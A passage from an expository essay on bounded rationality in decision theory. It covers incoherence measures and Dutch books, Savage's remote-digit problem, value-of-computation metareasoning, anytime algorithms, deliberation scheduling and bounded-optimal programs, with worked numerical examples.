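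Another worry is where the standard gets its authority. Savage asked his readers to consider how they would react if they caught themselves violating a postulate, which is partly a question about psychology. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concluded that the argument for the postulates relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. If he is right, a defender cannot dismiss the evidence about how people choose just by saying that the theory is normative.

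Philosophers have since developed the view for degrees of belief, or credences. In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen argued that logic constrains rational belief mainly by requiring credences to obey the laws of probability, and that this is a reasonable standard even though no human can meet it. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel asks what an unreachable standard offers people who always fall short of it. A review of her book, *Settling the Unsettled*, gives the example of an unproven mathematical theorem. Most people would understandably give it a credence of 0.5, but the ideal credence is 1 if the theorem follows from the axioms.

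Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that rationality comes in degrees. Less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action, so getting closer to the ideal is worthwhile even for someone who will never reach it. Her theory evaluates credences. Whether a person is obliged to have better ones, or is at fault for not having them, is a separate question, so she can reply to the objection that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

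### Measuring the distance from the ideal

The best-known way to measure an agent's distance from the ideal uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent's credences make acceptable but that together lose money whatever happens. Credences are incoherent if and only if they allow a Dutch book.

The size of the loss alone is a poor measure of incoherence, because doubling every bet doubles the loss while the credences stay the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the loss by a measure of how large the bets are. Suppose the agent will pay a price pᵢ for a ticket with an uncertain payout Xᵢ, and a bettor sells it aᵢ of these tickets. The agent's total gain is

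Σ aᵢ(Xᵢ − pᵢ)

If this is negative in every possible state of the world, the agent has a sure loss, equal to the smallest loss it makes in any state. The rate of incoherence is the largest ratio of sure loss to bet size that a bettor can achieve by varying the numbers aᵢ. (If the agent also sells at its price, some of these numbers can be negative.)

In one of their examples, an agent pays 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if an event happens and 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. It pays 1.2 for the pair and always gets back 1, so it loses 0.2, or 0.1 per ticket. The bettor selling the tickets can't increase the guaranteed loss per ticket by selling unequal numbers of the two. If the bettor sells more than one and a half times as many of one ticket as of the other, the agent is no longer certain to lose.

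There is more than one reasonable way to measure the size of the bets. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish and colleagues proposed two, based on what each side of a bet risks, and by 2002 they had at least six. Dividing the guaranteed loss by the 1.2 that the agent risks gives a rate of about 0.17, and dividing it by the 0.8 that the bettor risks gives 0.25. A rate of incoherence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

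*A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed‐Level Testing* (2002) uses these rates to show that a simple rule of thumb is only slightly incoherent. Many statisticians test every hypothesis at the 5% level, however precise their data are. Schervish and colleagues consider a quantity that is either 0 or 1, a single noisy measurement of it, and equal costs for the two possible errors. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the 5% test is best for someone who starts with a credence of 0.76 that the quantity is 0. If the standard deviation is 2, the test is best for someone who starts with a credence of 0.67. The precision of an instrument isn't evidence about the quantity, so a statistician who uses the same test in both cases is incoherent. But the highest rate of incoherence is only about 0.08 of what the statistician puts at risk, half the figure for the agent with two prices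 of 0.6.

Another approach measures how far an agent's credences are from the nearest coherent ones. If an agent has credences of 0.6 and 0.6 in a proposition and its negation, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and the straight-line distance is about 0.14. Staffel's earlier paper *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares both kinds of measure, because she thinks they can explain how human beings can approximate the ideal.

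### Savage's difficulty with the remote digit

Savage knew in 1954 that his theory assumed logical omniscience about decidable mathematical questions, so he doubted that a fully formal theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures was possible.

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage described a problem for the theory itself. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the postulates only by computing the digit, which wastes money if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether this would lead to paradox. (Ian Hacking's reply, which weakens the logical requirement, belongs to the fifth view.) The question is consistent with Savage's letters. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*,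 found that Savage defended the theory as a norm but would have carefully considered a more realistic set of axioms if his critics had produced one.

A defender of the first view can answer that the postulates set a standard and that nobody has to meet it regardless of the effort involved. The bettor who guesses has imperfect credences, but she was sensible to keep her $5. This fairly answers the charge that the theory recommends wasting money. However, the standard covers only part of what makes her choice good, because the theory does not assess her sensible decision not to compute. To assess it, the theory would have to count the resources that thinking uses, as the second view does.

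### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

A single step towards the ideal can also create a sure loss. Suppose an agent will pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 1, and 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 0. It pays 1 for the pair and gets back 1. The agent then computes that the digit is 1 and correctly raises its price for the first ticket to 1, but runs out of time before it revises the second price. It now pays 1.5 for the pair and still gets back 1, a sure loss of 0.5.

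Economists call the general problem the theory of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. When one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, satisfying more of the other conditions can make the outcome worse.

How bad the step was depends on what the bettor knows. Someone who already knew the digit could have exploited the agent before the change by selling it a worthless ticket on 0 for 0.5. On the ideal theory, this was already a sure loss because the digit cannot be 0. The table gives the rate of incoherence per ticket in both cases, assuming the agent buys and sells at its prices.

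| Prices for "digit is 1" and "digit is 0" | Bettor knows only that the digit is 0 or 1 | Bettor knows that the digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step does no harm by the ideal theory's standard, which is the one used in the last column. But it exposes the agent to bettors who know no more about π than the agent did at the start, and an agent with limited computing power is likely to meet many of them.

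The defenders reply that an agent should choose its steps carefully. According to Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel shows that any incoherent credences can be moved towards coherence in some way that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and to reduce the agent's exposure to Dutch books. For example, lowering prices of 1 and 0.5 by 0.25 each, to 0.75 and 0.25, removes the sure loss. It also improves accuracy, if error is measured as the sum of the squared distances from the truth. The error falls from 0.25 to 0.125 if the digit is 1, and from 1.25 to 1.125 if it is 0.

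This answers the claim that approximation is pointless, but the result is odd here because the agent has lowered a price that was exactly right. It would do much better to keep that price at 1 and cut the other to 0. Its computation gives it a good reason to do so, but coherence between the two prices is no reason to prefer that repair to the other.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that the more coherent of two agents is better. If the digit is 1, an incoherent agent with prices of 0.9 and 0.2 is much closer to the truth than a coherent agent with prices of 0.1 and 0.9. Separately, Konek thinks Staffel's strategy needs a small change because avoiding Dutch books is not the main practical benefit of having good credences.

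### What an agent that must choose now still lacks

Savage himself complained that the theory does not help a person decide which of two inconsistent opinions to give up. His example is someone who considers all 32 outcomes of five coin tosses equally likely, but also thinks that four or five heads are more likely than heads on the first two tosses. The first opinion gives these events probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32, which contradicts the second. The person at least knows that she has made a mistake. Most people would keep the first opinion because they feel surer of it, but Savage knew of no way to make "surer" precise.

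Finding such a mistake can be as hard as any of the problems that make ideal decision theory infeasible. For example, an agent might give a credence of 0.5 to the claim that a random assignment of values solves the NP-complete logic puzzle from the discussion of Bayesian networks. If the puzzle has no solution, the claim is certainly false and the credence is incoherent. An agent that could always check its own coherence quickly could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

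The π bet shows a further gap, because moving towards the ideal prices is guaranteed to help but the agent can't tell which direction that is. It hasn't computed the digit, so its prices are 0.5 and 0.5, while the ideal prices are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 brings it closer to the ideal if the digit is 1 and takes it further away if the digit is 0.

One argument that 0.5 is the better price relies on giving each digit a probability of one half, which the ideal theory rules out. The squared error of 0.5 is 0.5 in both cases, while the error of the other prices is 0.18 or 0.98, which averages 0.58 under those probabilities. Because the theory rules them out, it cannot justify choosing the second option in the π bet, which pays 0.6 whatever the digit is. Nor does the theory include a way to decide whether an agent with a minute left should spend it computing.

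## Second view: thinking is an act whose cost and benefit can be weighed

Suppose the π bet concerns an earlier digit, which the bettor's computer can work out in a minute. She can take either option now, or run the computer first and then choose. On the second view, decision theory should treat running the computer as a third option, with an expected utility that depends on how much knowing the digit would help her and what she gives up by spending the minute. She still maximises expected utility, as in the ideal theory, but her options now include ways of thinking.

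The statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality. A type I rational agent obeys the axioms of decision theory however much time and effort the reasoning takes, while a type II rational agent takes that time and effort into account. Good drew this distinction in 1952, according to *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989). In 1968 he proposed using the idea to control how a chess program searches. Computer scientists developed it into working methods in the late 1980s. Horvitz and colleagues applied it to medical decisions, Dean and Boddy to anytime algorithms, and Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, to programs that play games.

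### From the value of information to the value of computation

The calculation comes from an older question about how much an agent should give up for an observation. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) describes a traveller who finds two trains at the station and doesn't know which one goes to her appointment. The timetable is upstairs, and both trains will have left by the time she has read it. She can read it and be sure of getting there, but late, or she can guess and either be on time or miss the appointment.

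Suppose arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late is worth 6 and missing the appointment is worth 0. If she has no idea which train is right, guessing is worth 5, so she should go upstairs. If she is 70% sure of one train, guessing is worth 7, so she should board it.

Icard credits Good with seeing that the same calculation works when the information comes from the agent's own thinking. This use of the calculation requires what Good called dynamic probabilities, which can change without the agent observing anything new.

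Write μᵢ for the agent's current estimate of the expected utility of option i. If it acts now, it takes the option with the highest estimate and expects maxᵢ μᵢ. A computation would give some result e, which the agent expects with probability P(e), and its estimates would then be μᵢ(e). It would take whichever option looked best after that result. The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement less the cost c:

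VOC = Σ P(e) × maxᵢ μᵢ(e) − maxᵢ μᵢ − c

where the sum runs over the possible results. If the computation is the last one the agent can carry out before acting, it should go ahead when this number is positive.

In the π bet, acting now is worth 0.6. The bettor considers it equally likely that the digit is 1 or 0. If she computes it and finds a 1, she takes the first option and gets 1. If she finds a 0, she takes the second and gets 0.6. Acting after computing the digit is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is 0.2 more than acting now, so she should compute the digit if that costs less than 0.2. This answers Savage's complaint that his theory would have people waste money on computing remote digits.

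The gain depends on how close the options are in expected payoff. If the certain payment were 0.9, she would gain only 0.05 on average from knowing the digit, because a digit of 1 would improve her payoff by just 0.1. The gain is largest, at 0.25, when the certain payment is 0.5 and she has no reason to prefer either option.

A computation is also worthless if no result would change the choice. Suppose a faster program guesses the digit correctly 55% of the time. Even when it returns a 1, the first option is worth only 0.55, so the bettor still takes the 0.6 and should pay nothing for the program. If it were right 70% of the time, she would take the first option when it returned a 1 and the 0.6 otherwise, and her expected payoff would rise to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65.

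Before costs are subtracted, the gain is never negative if the agent's estimates meet a condition that Icard sets out. The current estimate for each option must equal the average of the estimates the agent expects to have after the computation. The first option in the π bet meets this condition, because it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 1 or 0 and its current estimate is 0.5. An agent can expect its estimate to change, but not to rise or fall on average. If it expected an average rise or fall, it should already have revised the estimate.

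Subtracting a single cost c assumes that delay reduces the value of every option equally. Schut and Wooldridge explain in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that Russell and Wefald made this assumption to separate the benefit of a computation from the cost of its time. The assumption often fails in medicine, where delaying a treatment may harm only the patients who need it. The agent then has to use the value each option will have when the computation ends. Horvitz also counted costs other than delay, such as a physician's inability to understand the reasons for a machine's recommendation.

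### Why judging one step at a time fails

Many computations change the agent's estimates but leave it with further computations to consider, so their value depends on what the agent does next. Considering every possible continuation is usually infeasible. Russell and Wefald therefore valued each step as if it were the last before acting. Under this one-step rule, the agent carries out the step with the highest value and stops when no step has a positive value.

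Suppose the agent can learn the digit of π only by running two computations, which cost 0.05 each. Each returns 0 or 1, and the digit is 1 if the two results differ and 0 if they match. After either computation alone, the probability that the digit is 1 is still one half. Under the one-step rule, each computation has a gain of 0 and a cost of 0.05, so the agent stops at once and takes the 0.6. But running both would gain 0.2 and cost 0.1, for a net gain of 0.1.

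The rule can fail in ordinary cases too, because an agent often needs several results to change its mind. Suppose one option is worth 0.6 for certain and the other is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent estimates the chance of success by running simulations. It starts out considering every success rate equally likely, so its estimate after s successes in n simulations is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

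After four successes in eight simulations, the estimate is 0.5. One more success would raise it to 0.545, and only three in a row would take it above 0.6. No single simulation can change the choice, so simulation stops under the one-step rule, however small the cost of each simulation. Running three more would gain about 0.0024 on average, which is worthwhile if each costs less than 0.0008.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the rule can stop too early but never too late. Whenever the rule calls for another computation, the best policy also continues, though perhaps with a different one. When the rule calls for stopping, that result is reliable only if the rule would also call for stopping after every possible series of further results.

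They propose a less short-sighted rule, the blinkered policy. Under this policy, the agent considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. In the example with two computations, both concern the first option, so the agent would find the net gain of 0.1. It can still miss gains that require examining more than one option.

Russell and Wefald called the one-step assumption "untenable in general", although their program used it to beat a conventional search at the board game Othello.

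### Choosing a stopping time in advance

An anytime algorithm may carry out millions of small steps, and calculating the value of each one would take too long. An agent can instead use a performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the algorithm's answer as a function of how long it has run. To build the profile, the designer runs the algorithm on many typical problems, records the quality of the answer at regular intervals and averages the results. The agent subtracts the loss from delay from the expected quality and stops when the difference is greatest.

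The table uses invented figures for a program that plans delivery routes.

| Seconds | Expected quality | Gain from the last second | Net value if a second costs 10 | Net value if a second costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 87 | 12 | 57 | 27 |
| 4 | 93 | 6 | 53 | 13 |
| 5 | 96 | 3 | 46 | −4 |

The agent should run the program for three seconds if each second costs 10, and for two if each costs 20. Each second gains less than the one before, so the agent only needs to look one second ahead and stop when the next gain is smaller than the cost.

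This shortcut doesn't work for computing a digit of π. Partial work on the digit gains nothing, so an agent that looks only one second ahead never starts. To decide correctly, the agent has to compare the full gain of 0.2 with the loss from running the whole computation.

If the agent doesn't know its deadline, it has to consider the risk of answering too late. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each second that time runs out and the agent gets nothing, and waiting has no other drawback. After two seconds its answer is worth 75. After three it would be worth 87, so waiting one more second is worth 0.9 × 87 = 78.3, and the agent should wait. Once it has the answer worth 87, waiting another second is worth only 0.9 × 93 = 83.7, so it should act.

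### Dividing time among several problems

An agent may have several problems to work on but only one processor. Deciding when to work on each problem, and for how long, is called deliberation scheduling. Schut and Wooldridge describe Boddy and Dean's method for an agent that knows when it must respond to each of several events. The agent has an anytime algorithm for each event and tries to maximize the total quality of its responses.

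Suppose event A occurs in three seconds and event B in five. Successive seconds of thinking about A gain 40, 20 and 10 points. Successive seconds of thinking about B gain 35, 25, 15, 8 and 4. The method works backwards from the last event:

1. Nothing the agent works out about A is useful once A has occurred, so B gets the last two seconds.
2. The method gives out the three earlier seconds one at a time, always to the algorithm that would gain more from another second. A's first second gains 40 and B's third gains 15, so A gets it. A's second second gains 20, so A gets that one too. A's third would gain only 10, so B gets the remaining second.
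3. The method puts the seconds in a usable order, with two on A followed by three on B.

The total is 135 points, with 60 for A and 75 for B. An agent that worked forwards and always took the largest immediate gain would spend one second on A and four on B, for a total of 123. It would use scarce time before event A for work on B that it could have done afterwards.

Boddy and Dean proved that their method gives the best schedule if the returns from thinking diminish and the value of each response doesn't depend on the others. They also extended the method to events whose timing is uncertain. One of their examples is a robot courier that divides its time between improving the order of its deliveries and planning the paths between them. Without diminishing returns, the method can fail for the same reason as the one-step rule. It may give no time to an algorithm that improves its answer only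 at the end.

### Changing the plan as the computation proceeds

A performance profile gives an average, so a particular run may go better or worse. Suppose the route planner intends to run for three seconds and loses 10 points for each second it runs, but after two seconds it already has a route worth 95 out of 100. Another second can add at most 5 points, less than the 10 it would lose, so it should stop. If it has a route worth only 40 after three seconds, and such runs usually gain another 20 points in the fourth second, it should continue. To make these adjustments, the agent needs a more detailed profile that gives the expected improvement for each level of quality reached.

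Horvitz and colleagues applied this kind of monitoring to intensive care. In their example, a 75-year-old patient suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and isn't ventilated, she could have a cardiac arrest. If she is ventilated but isn't in respiratory failure, doctors may find it hard to wean her off the ventilator, and she faces a long hospital stay with a risk of pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold.

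The program calculates this probability in a Bayesian network of 37 variables. One loop cutset splits the calculation into 144 simpler ones. Each takes about 12 seconds on the computer Horvitz and colleagues used, so all 144 would take nearly half an hour. But the program can calculate upper and lower bounds on the final probability at any point before it finishes. In a typical case, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, from 1 at the start to 0.25 after 72 seconds.

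Suppose the threshold is 0.4. If the bounds after 72 seconds are 0.5 and 0.75, the program can recommend the ventilator immediately, because the exact probability would not change the choice. If the bounds are 0.3 and 0.55, further computation could change the recommendation. The program then weighs the expected benefit of narrower bounds against the harm from delay. If the benefit is greater, it computes for a short time and checks again.

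The threshold, meaning the probability needed to justify treatment, also rises while the program is running, because treatment does less good the longer a patient has been in respiratory failure.

### Choosing computations as a sequence of decisions

Hay and colleagues describe a general way to plan a series of computations. They treat it as a Markov decision process, the same model that researchers use for actions in the world, but here each state consists of the results the agent has obtained so far. In any state, the agent can stop and take the option with the highest estimate, or it can pay c for another computation and move to a new state that depends on the result. The value of a state s is

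V(s) = max{ maxᵢ μᵢ(s), maxₖ [ −c + Σ P(e | s, k) × V(s, e) ] }

where k is a computation, e is one of its possible results, and (s, e) is the state in which the agent has added e to its earlier results.

In the example with two computations, the agent can work backwards. With both results, it expects 0.8. After the first computation, it can stop with 0.6, or carry out the second at a cost of 0.05 and expect 0.75, so it should continue. At the start, it can stop with 0.6, or carry out both computations and expect 0.70 after both costs, so it should carry out both. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of computation in this way, as the improvement from carrying out a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. On that definition, the first computation is worth 0.1 instead of −0.05.

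The value of perfect information is what an agent would gain by learning the true value of every option. Hay and colleagues proved that, under the best policy, the average number of computations is at most this value divided by c, the cost of each computation. In the π bet, the value of perfect information is 0.2, so if each computation costs 0.05, the agent should do at most four on average.

In a particular case, however, the best policy can use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3, which the agent considers equally likely. If the agent simulates the second option and sees one success and one failure, the two results cancel out, and it is exactly as uncertain as when it started. If a simulation was worth running at the start, another is worth running now, however many the agent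 has already run. This could happen any number of times in a row, although long runs are very unlikely.

The computations can also differ in kind. Icard adapts an example from Hacking in which a scientist has to tell the local authorities whether roads are likely to be icy. She can give her best guess, run a quick simulation or attempt an exact calculation that might never finish. She can also spend time checking whether the exact calculation is feasible. With the probabilities and costs Icard assumes, she does best to check first, then do the exact calculation if it is feasible and the simulation if it isn't.

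### How choosing computations differs from a bandit problem

Choosing what to think about resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to learn which is best while playing. Some game-playing programs have used bandit methods to decide which moves to simulate. MoGo, a successful program for the board game Go, was based on one such method, called UCT.

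Hay and colleagues argue that choosing which move to simulate is not a bandit problem. A gambler who tries a bad slot machine loses money, but simulating a bad move usually takes a program no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods therefore spend too few simulations on moves that currently look poor. They also have no rule for when to stop, because they are designed for an endless series of trials, whereas a program eventually has to make its move.

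There is a deeper mathematical difference. In the standard bandit problem, one can give each machine a score that depends only on its own record, and the best policy always plays the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show with an example that no such score exists for computations. One option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Finding out the value of either reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent already knows the value of a third option.

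| Value of the third option | Act at once | Examine the first option first | Examine the second option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The agent should begin with the first option if the third is worth 0, and with the second if the third is worth 1. The third option matters because the agent can fall back on it if a result is disappointing. A fallback worth 1 is much better than the 0.25 that the second option might be worth, so it is more useful to find out whether the second option is bad.

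### Thinking by imagining outcomes

Cognitive scientists have used the same approach to explain how people think. In resource-rational analysis, they ask which way of thinking would serve people best, given the time and effort it takes. Russek et al. (2025) note that people make good decisions even in tasks that require planning several steps ahead, although the brain's resources are very limited. Researchers have recently begun applying these principles to language models.

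One hypothesis is that people judge their options by imagining a few possible outcomes. Icard discusses work by Edward Vul and colleagues, who found that imagining only one outcome is often best if each one has a cost. Suppose an agent has two options, the right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and each imagined outcome points to the right choice with probability 0.7. The agent chooses correctly half the time if it guesses, 70% of the time if it imagines one outcome, and 78.4% of the time if it imagines three and goes with the majority. Imagining one outcome is therefore best if each costs between about 0.04 and 0.2.

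### Where the estimates come from

All these calculations rely on probabilities for the results of computations the agent hasn't carried out. Icard points out that this is demanding, because the agent needs beliefs about how its own beliefs are likely to change. In the π bet, it is easy to give each result a probability of one half, but an agent facing an unfamiliar problem may have no idea how likely another minute of thought is to change its mind.

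Working out how much to think also takes time, and it can take longer when each step of thinking has a lower cost. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.6 and an option whose success rate the agent estimates by simulation, a bound proved by Hay and colleagues implies that the best policy runs at most 21 simulations if the cost of each, c, is 0.01, and at most 237 if c is 0.001. The work needed to find the best policy grows with the square of 1/c, so it is about a hundred times greater in the second case. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the value of computation while a decision is pending can involve significant overhead.

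The usual reply is that much of this work can happen in advance. A performance profile, for example, is a set of estimates learned from earlier runs. Horvitz and colleagues wanted their program to use idle time to generate plausible medical cases and record how quickly its bounds narrowed, so it would have these estimates ready for a real patient. Programs that search through moves can group computations by easily detected features and learn from experience how valuable each group tends to be.

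A designer can also work out a simple rule beforehand and build it into the agent. Icard simulated agents that drew samples from a model of their environment before deciding, with payoffs between 0 and 100. One agent chose how many samples to draw based on how many points it lost for each one. It drew 15 when the loss was smallest, one when it was largest, and two, four or nine in between. Even though Icard deducted the points for an extra sample when it consulted this rule, it averaged 68.5 points, compared with 67.4 for the best agents that always drew the same number. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* likewise reports, from experiments with Protos, a program for medical decisions, that it can be worth spending some computation on how best to solve a problem.

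These results answer the objection for familiar kinds of problem. But Icard chose the rule himself, and the agent paid nothing for the work of designing it. As he notes, rules like this don't transfer to other problems. Learned estimates also often violate the condition that current estimates equal the average of later ones. Icard thinks a simple, inconsistent model may still serve a limited agent better than an accurate but complex one. If so, the agent no longer works out the best use of its time, and it follows a rule that does well on average in the situations its designer expected. (Whether an agent that does try to work this out faces an endless regress is a separate question.)

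## Third view: judge the program, not the single choice

People who hold the third view accept that an agent following a rule its designer chose in advance will sometimes stop thinking too soon and sometimes too late. They think decision theory should judge the agent's program by its results over a range of situations, and compare it only with other programs that the same machine could run. A program that does at least as well as all of these is bounded-optimal.

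Horvitz used the term in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian defined it exactly in 1995. Russell and Subramanian moved from choices to programs because a designer controls only the program, and there may be no program that can take the best action in every situation. They object to the second view for a similar reason, since finding the best sequence of computations for each decision also takes computation. They note that the two views coincide if the designer builds an agent for a single decision in a single situation.

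### The best program a machine can run

Let M be a machine with finite speed and memory, and let L_M be the set of programs it can run. Write Agent(l, M) for the agent function that program l implements on M. The set of feasible agent functions is then

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M}

The designer has a utility function U, which gives a number to each possible history of the world, and a range E of environments that the agent might face, each with a probability p(e). The value of a program is the utility of the history it produces, averaged over those environments:

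V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × U(the history that l produces on M in environment e)

The bounded-optimal program is the one in L_M with the highest V. Ideal decision theory also maximises expected utility, but over all agent functions, including those outside the feasible set.

This definition doesn't need a separate penalty for time spent thinking. If a mail sorter is still reading one address when the next letter arrives and jams the machine, the jam is part of the history and lowers U. The program doesn't have to contain any probabilities or utilities, because U is part of the designer's problem. A program that looks up its moves in a table is bounded-optimal if no other program on M does better.

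This demand, unlike the ideal theory's, can always be met, because only finitely many programs fit on M and at least one of them does as well as any other. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell says he was looking for a definition of intelligence that "would necessarily have a solution".

Suppose a personal computer that plays tournament chess against grandmasters has 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions, including the clock. Russell and Subramanian did not identify that program and turned to a simpler problem.

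### Three rules and an unknown deadline

In the simpler problem, an agent faces a series of separate decisions and has a set of rules for making them. Each rule takes a fixed time and then recommends an action with a known expected reward. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the agent follows the best rule it has completed.

Suppose there are three rules. The first takes 2 seconds and is worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7.

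With a fixed deadline of 6 seconds, the third rule never finishes, so the best program runs the second rule alone. If there is no deadline but each second subtracts 0.05 from an answer's value, the first rule is worth 0.2 − 0.10 = 0.10, the second 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and the third 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, so the best program runs the third alone. A single rule is always enough in these two cases, because the designer knows in advance how long the agent should compute and an earlier, worse answer would be useless.

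Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives. An agent that runs the first rule and then the second has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer worth 0.2 for the next 5, and an answer worth 0.5 for the last 3. Its program has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Program | Chance of having no answer at the deadline | Value |
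|---|---|---|
| First rule | 20% | 0.16 |
| Second rule | 50% | 0.25 |
| Third rule | 70% | 0.21 |
| First, then second | 20% | 0.25 |
| First, then third | 20% | 0.21 |

The third rule gives the best answers but scores only 0.21, because it usually doesn't finish. Running the first rule before the second scores the same on average as running the second alone, because the gain from having an early answer exactly equals the loss from delaying the second rule by 2 seconds. If the first rule took 1 second instead of 2, running both would score 0.30, higher than any rule run alone.

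### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested this idea on a simulation of the automated mail sorter. An existing sorter used one neural network on a chip to read addresses, and Russell and Subramanian asked whether several networks in sequence would do better.

The example has 40 candidate networks with running times from 1 to 40. A network that ran for time t read the address correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). A correctly sorted letter was worth 1 and a letter in the wrong bin was worth 0. The sorter could also send a letter to a reject bin without any computation. Letters arrived at random intervals, and a signal announced each arrival, so the sorter never jammed.

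Only lists that run from worse networks to better ones need considering, but with 40 networks that still leaves 2^40 lists, or about a trillion. Dynamic programming finds the best list by building it up from the best shorter lists. The number of steps it takes grows in proportion to n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. In this case, n²L is about 1.3 million.

At six letters a minute, the rate at which both did best, the best sequence achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network on the same hardware. Running a quick network before a slow one gives the sorter an answer to use if the next letter comes early, so it rejects fewer letters. In another test, letters arrived every 20 seconds on average. As the intervals became more irregular, the single network did worse, while the sequence was hardly affected.

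The 7% depends on an assumed accuracy formula. The example also assumed that the designer knew the quality of every network and the distribution of arrivals. A designer without this knowledge could learn the rules and their qualities from experience. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program is at most ε + 2δ worse than the best one. For example, if ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04.

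### Programs that need only a faster machine

For most realistic machines, nobody can prove that a program is exactly the best. Small changes in speed or memory can also change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property that ignores constant factors, as complexity theory does when it compares algorithms.

Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

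V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. The program may lose to a rival on equal hardware, but one fixed increase in speed would let it match every rival in all sufficiently complex environments. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs decide for themselves how long to run, and the world won't slow down for them.

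The most useful result is for a designer who doesn't know what kind of time pressure the agent will face. She finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and has the agent run them one after another. The same doubling turns a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. On a machine four times faster, the combined program is at least as good at every moment as any other program on the original machine.

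The extra speed makes up for the doubling, which can delay an answer by up to a factor of four. (If the program in each slot is itself only asymptotically bounded-optimal, its own factor k multiplies the four.)

With the three rules, the 1-second slot is empty, the 2-second and 4-second slots both contain the first rule, and the 8-second slot contains the third. On a machine four times as fast, the agent has an answer worth 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine runs the first rule and then the second, and has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7 seconds.

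The guarantee requires the faster machine. On the original machine, the combined program would finish the third rule after 11 seconds, later than any possible deadline, and would score 0.16 instead of 0.25. The program also needs either a signal at the deadline or a preset quality at which to stop. The right preset quality depends on how much each second of delay lowers the score.

### Charging an agent for the program it picks

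Russell and Subramanian's designer chooses a program for someone else to run. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, have the decision maker choose one for herself and pay for its complexity. The options are Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of programs. Complexity can mean running time, memory, the length of the program or how hard the program is to think of. The expected utility of a program is

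Σ Pr(s, x) × u(s, x, a, c)

where x is the input, s is the state of the world, a is the action the program outputs and c is its complexity in that case.

In the main example, someone is asked whether a number is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. For a large number, many people would pass. In the model this can be the best choice, because a program that tests the number properly may cost more than it earns, and one that guesses may lose money.

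If she picks the program after she sees the number, the best program is one that immediately prints the right answer, but she can't tell which one that is. If she picks it beforehand, the program has to handle any number that might come up.

Even then, she may not know how long a program will run or whether its answers are right, although both are mathematical facts. Halpern and Pass therefore give probability to impossible states, such as one in which 15 is prime. (Whether a rational agent may do this is a question for the fifth view.)

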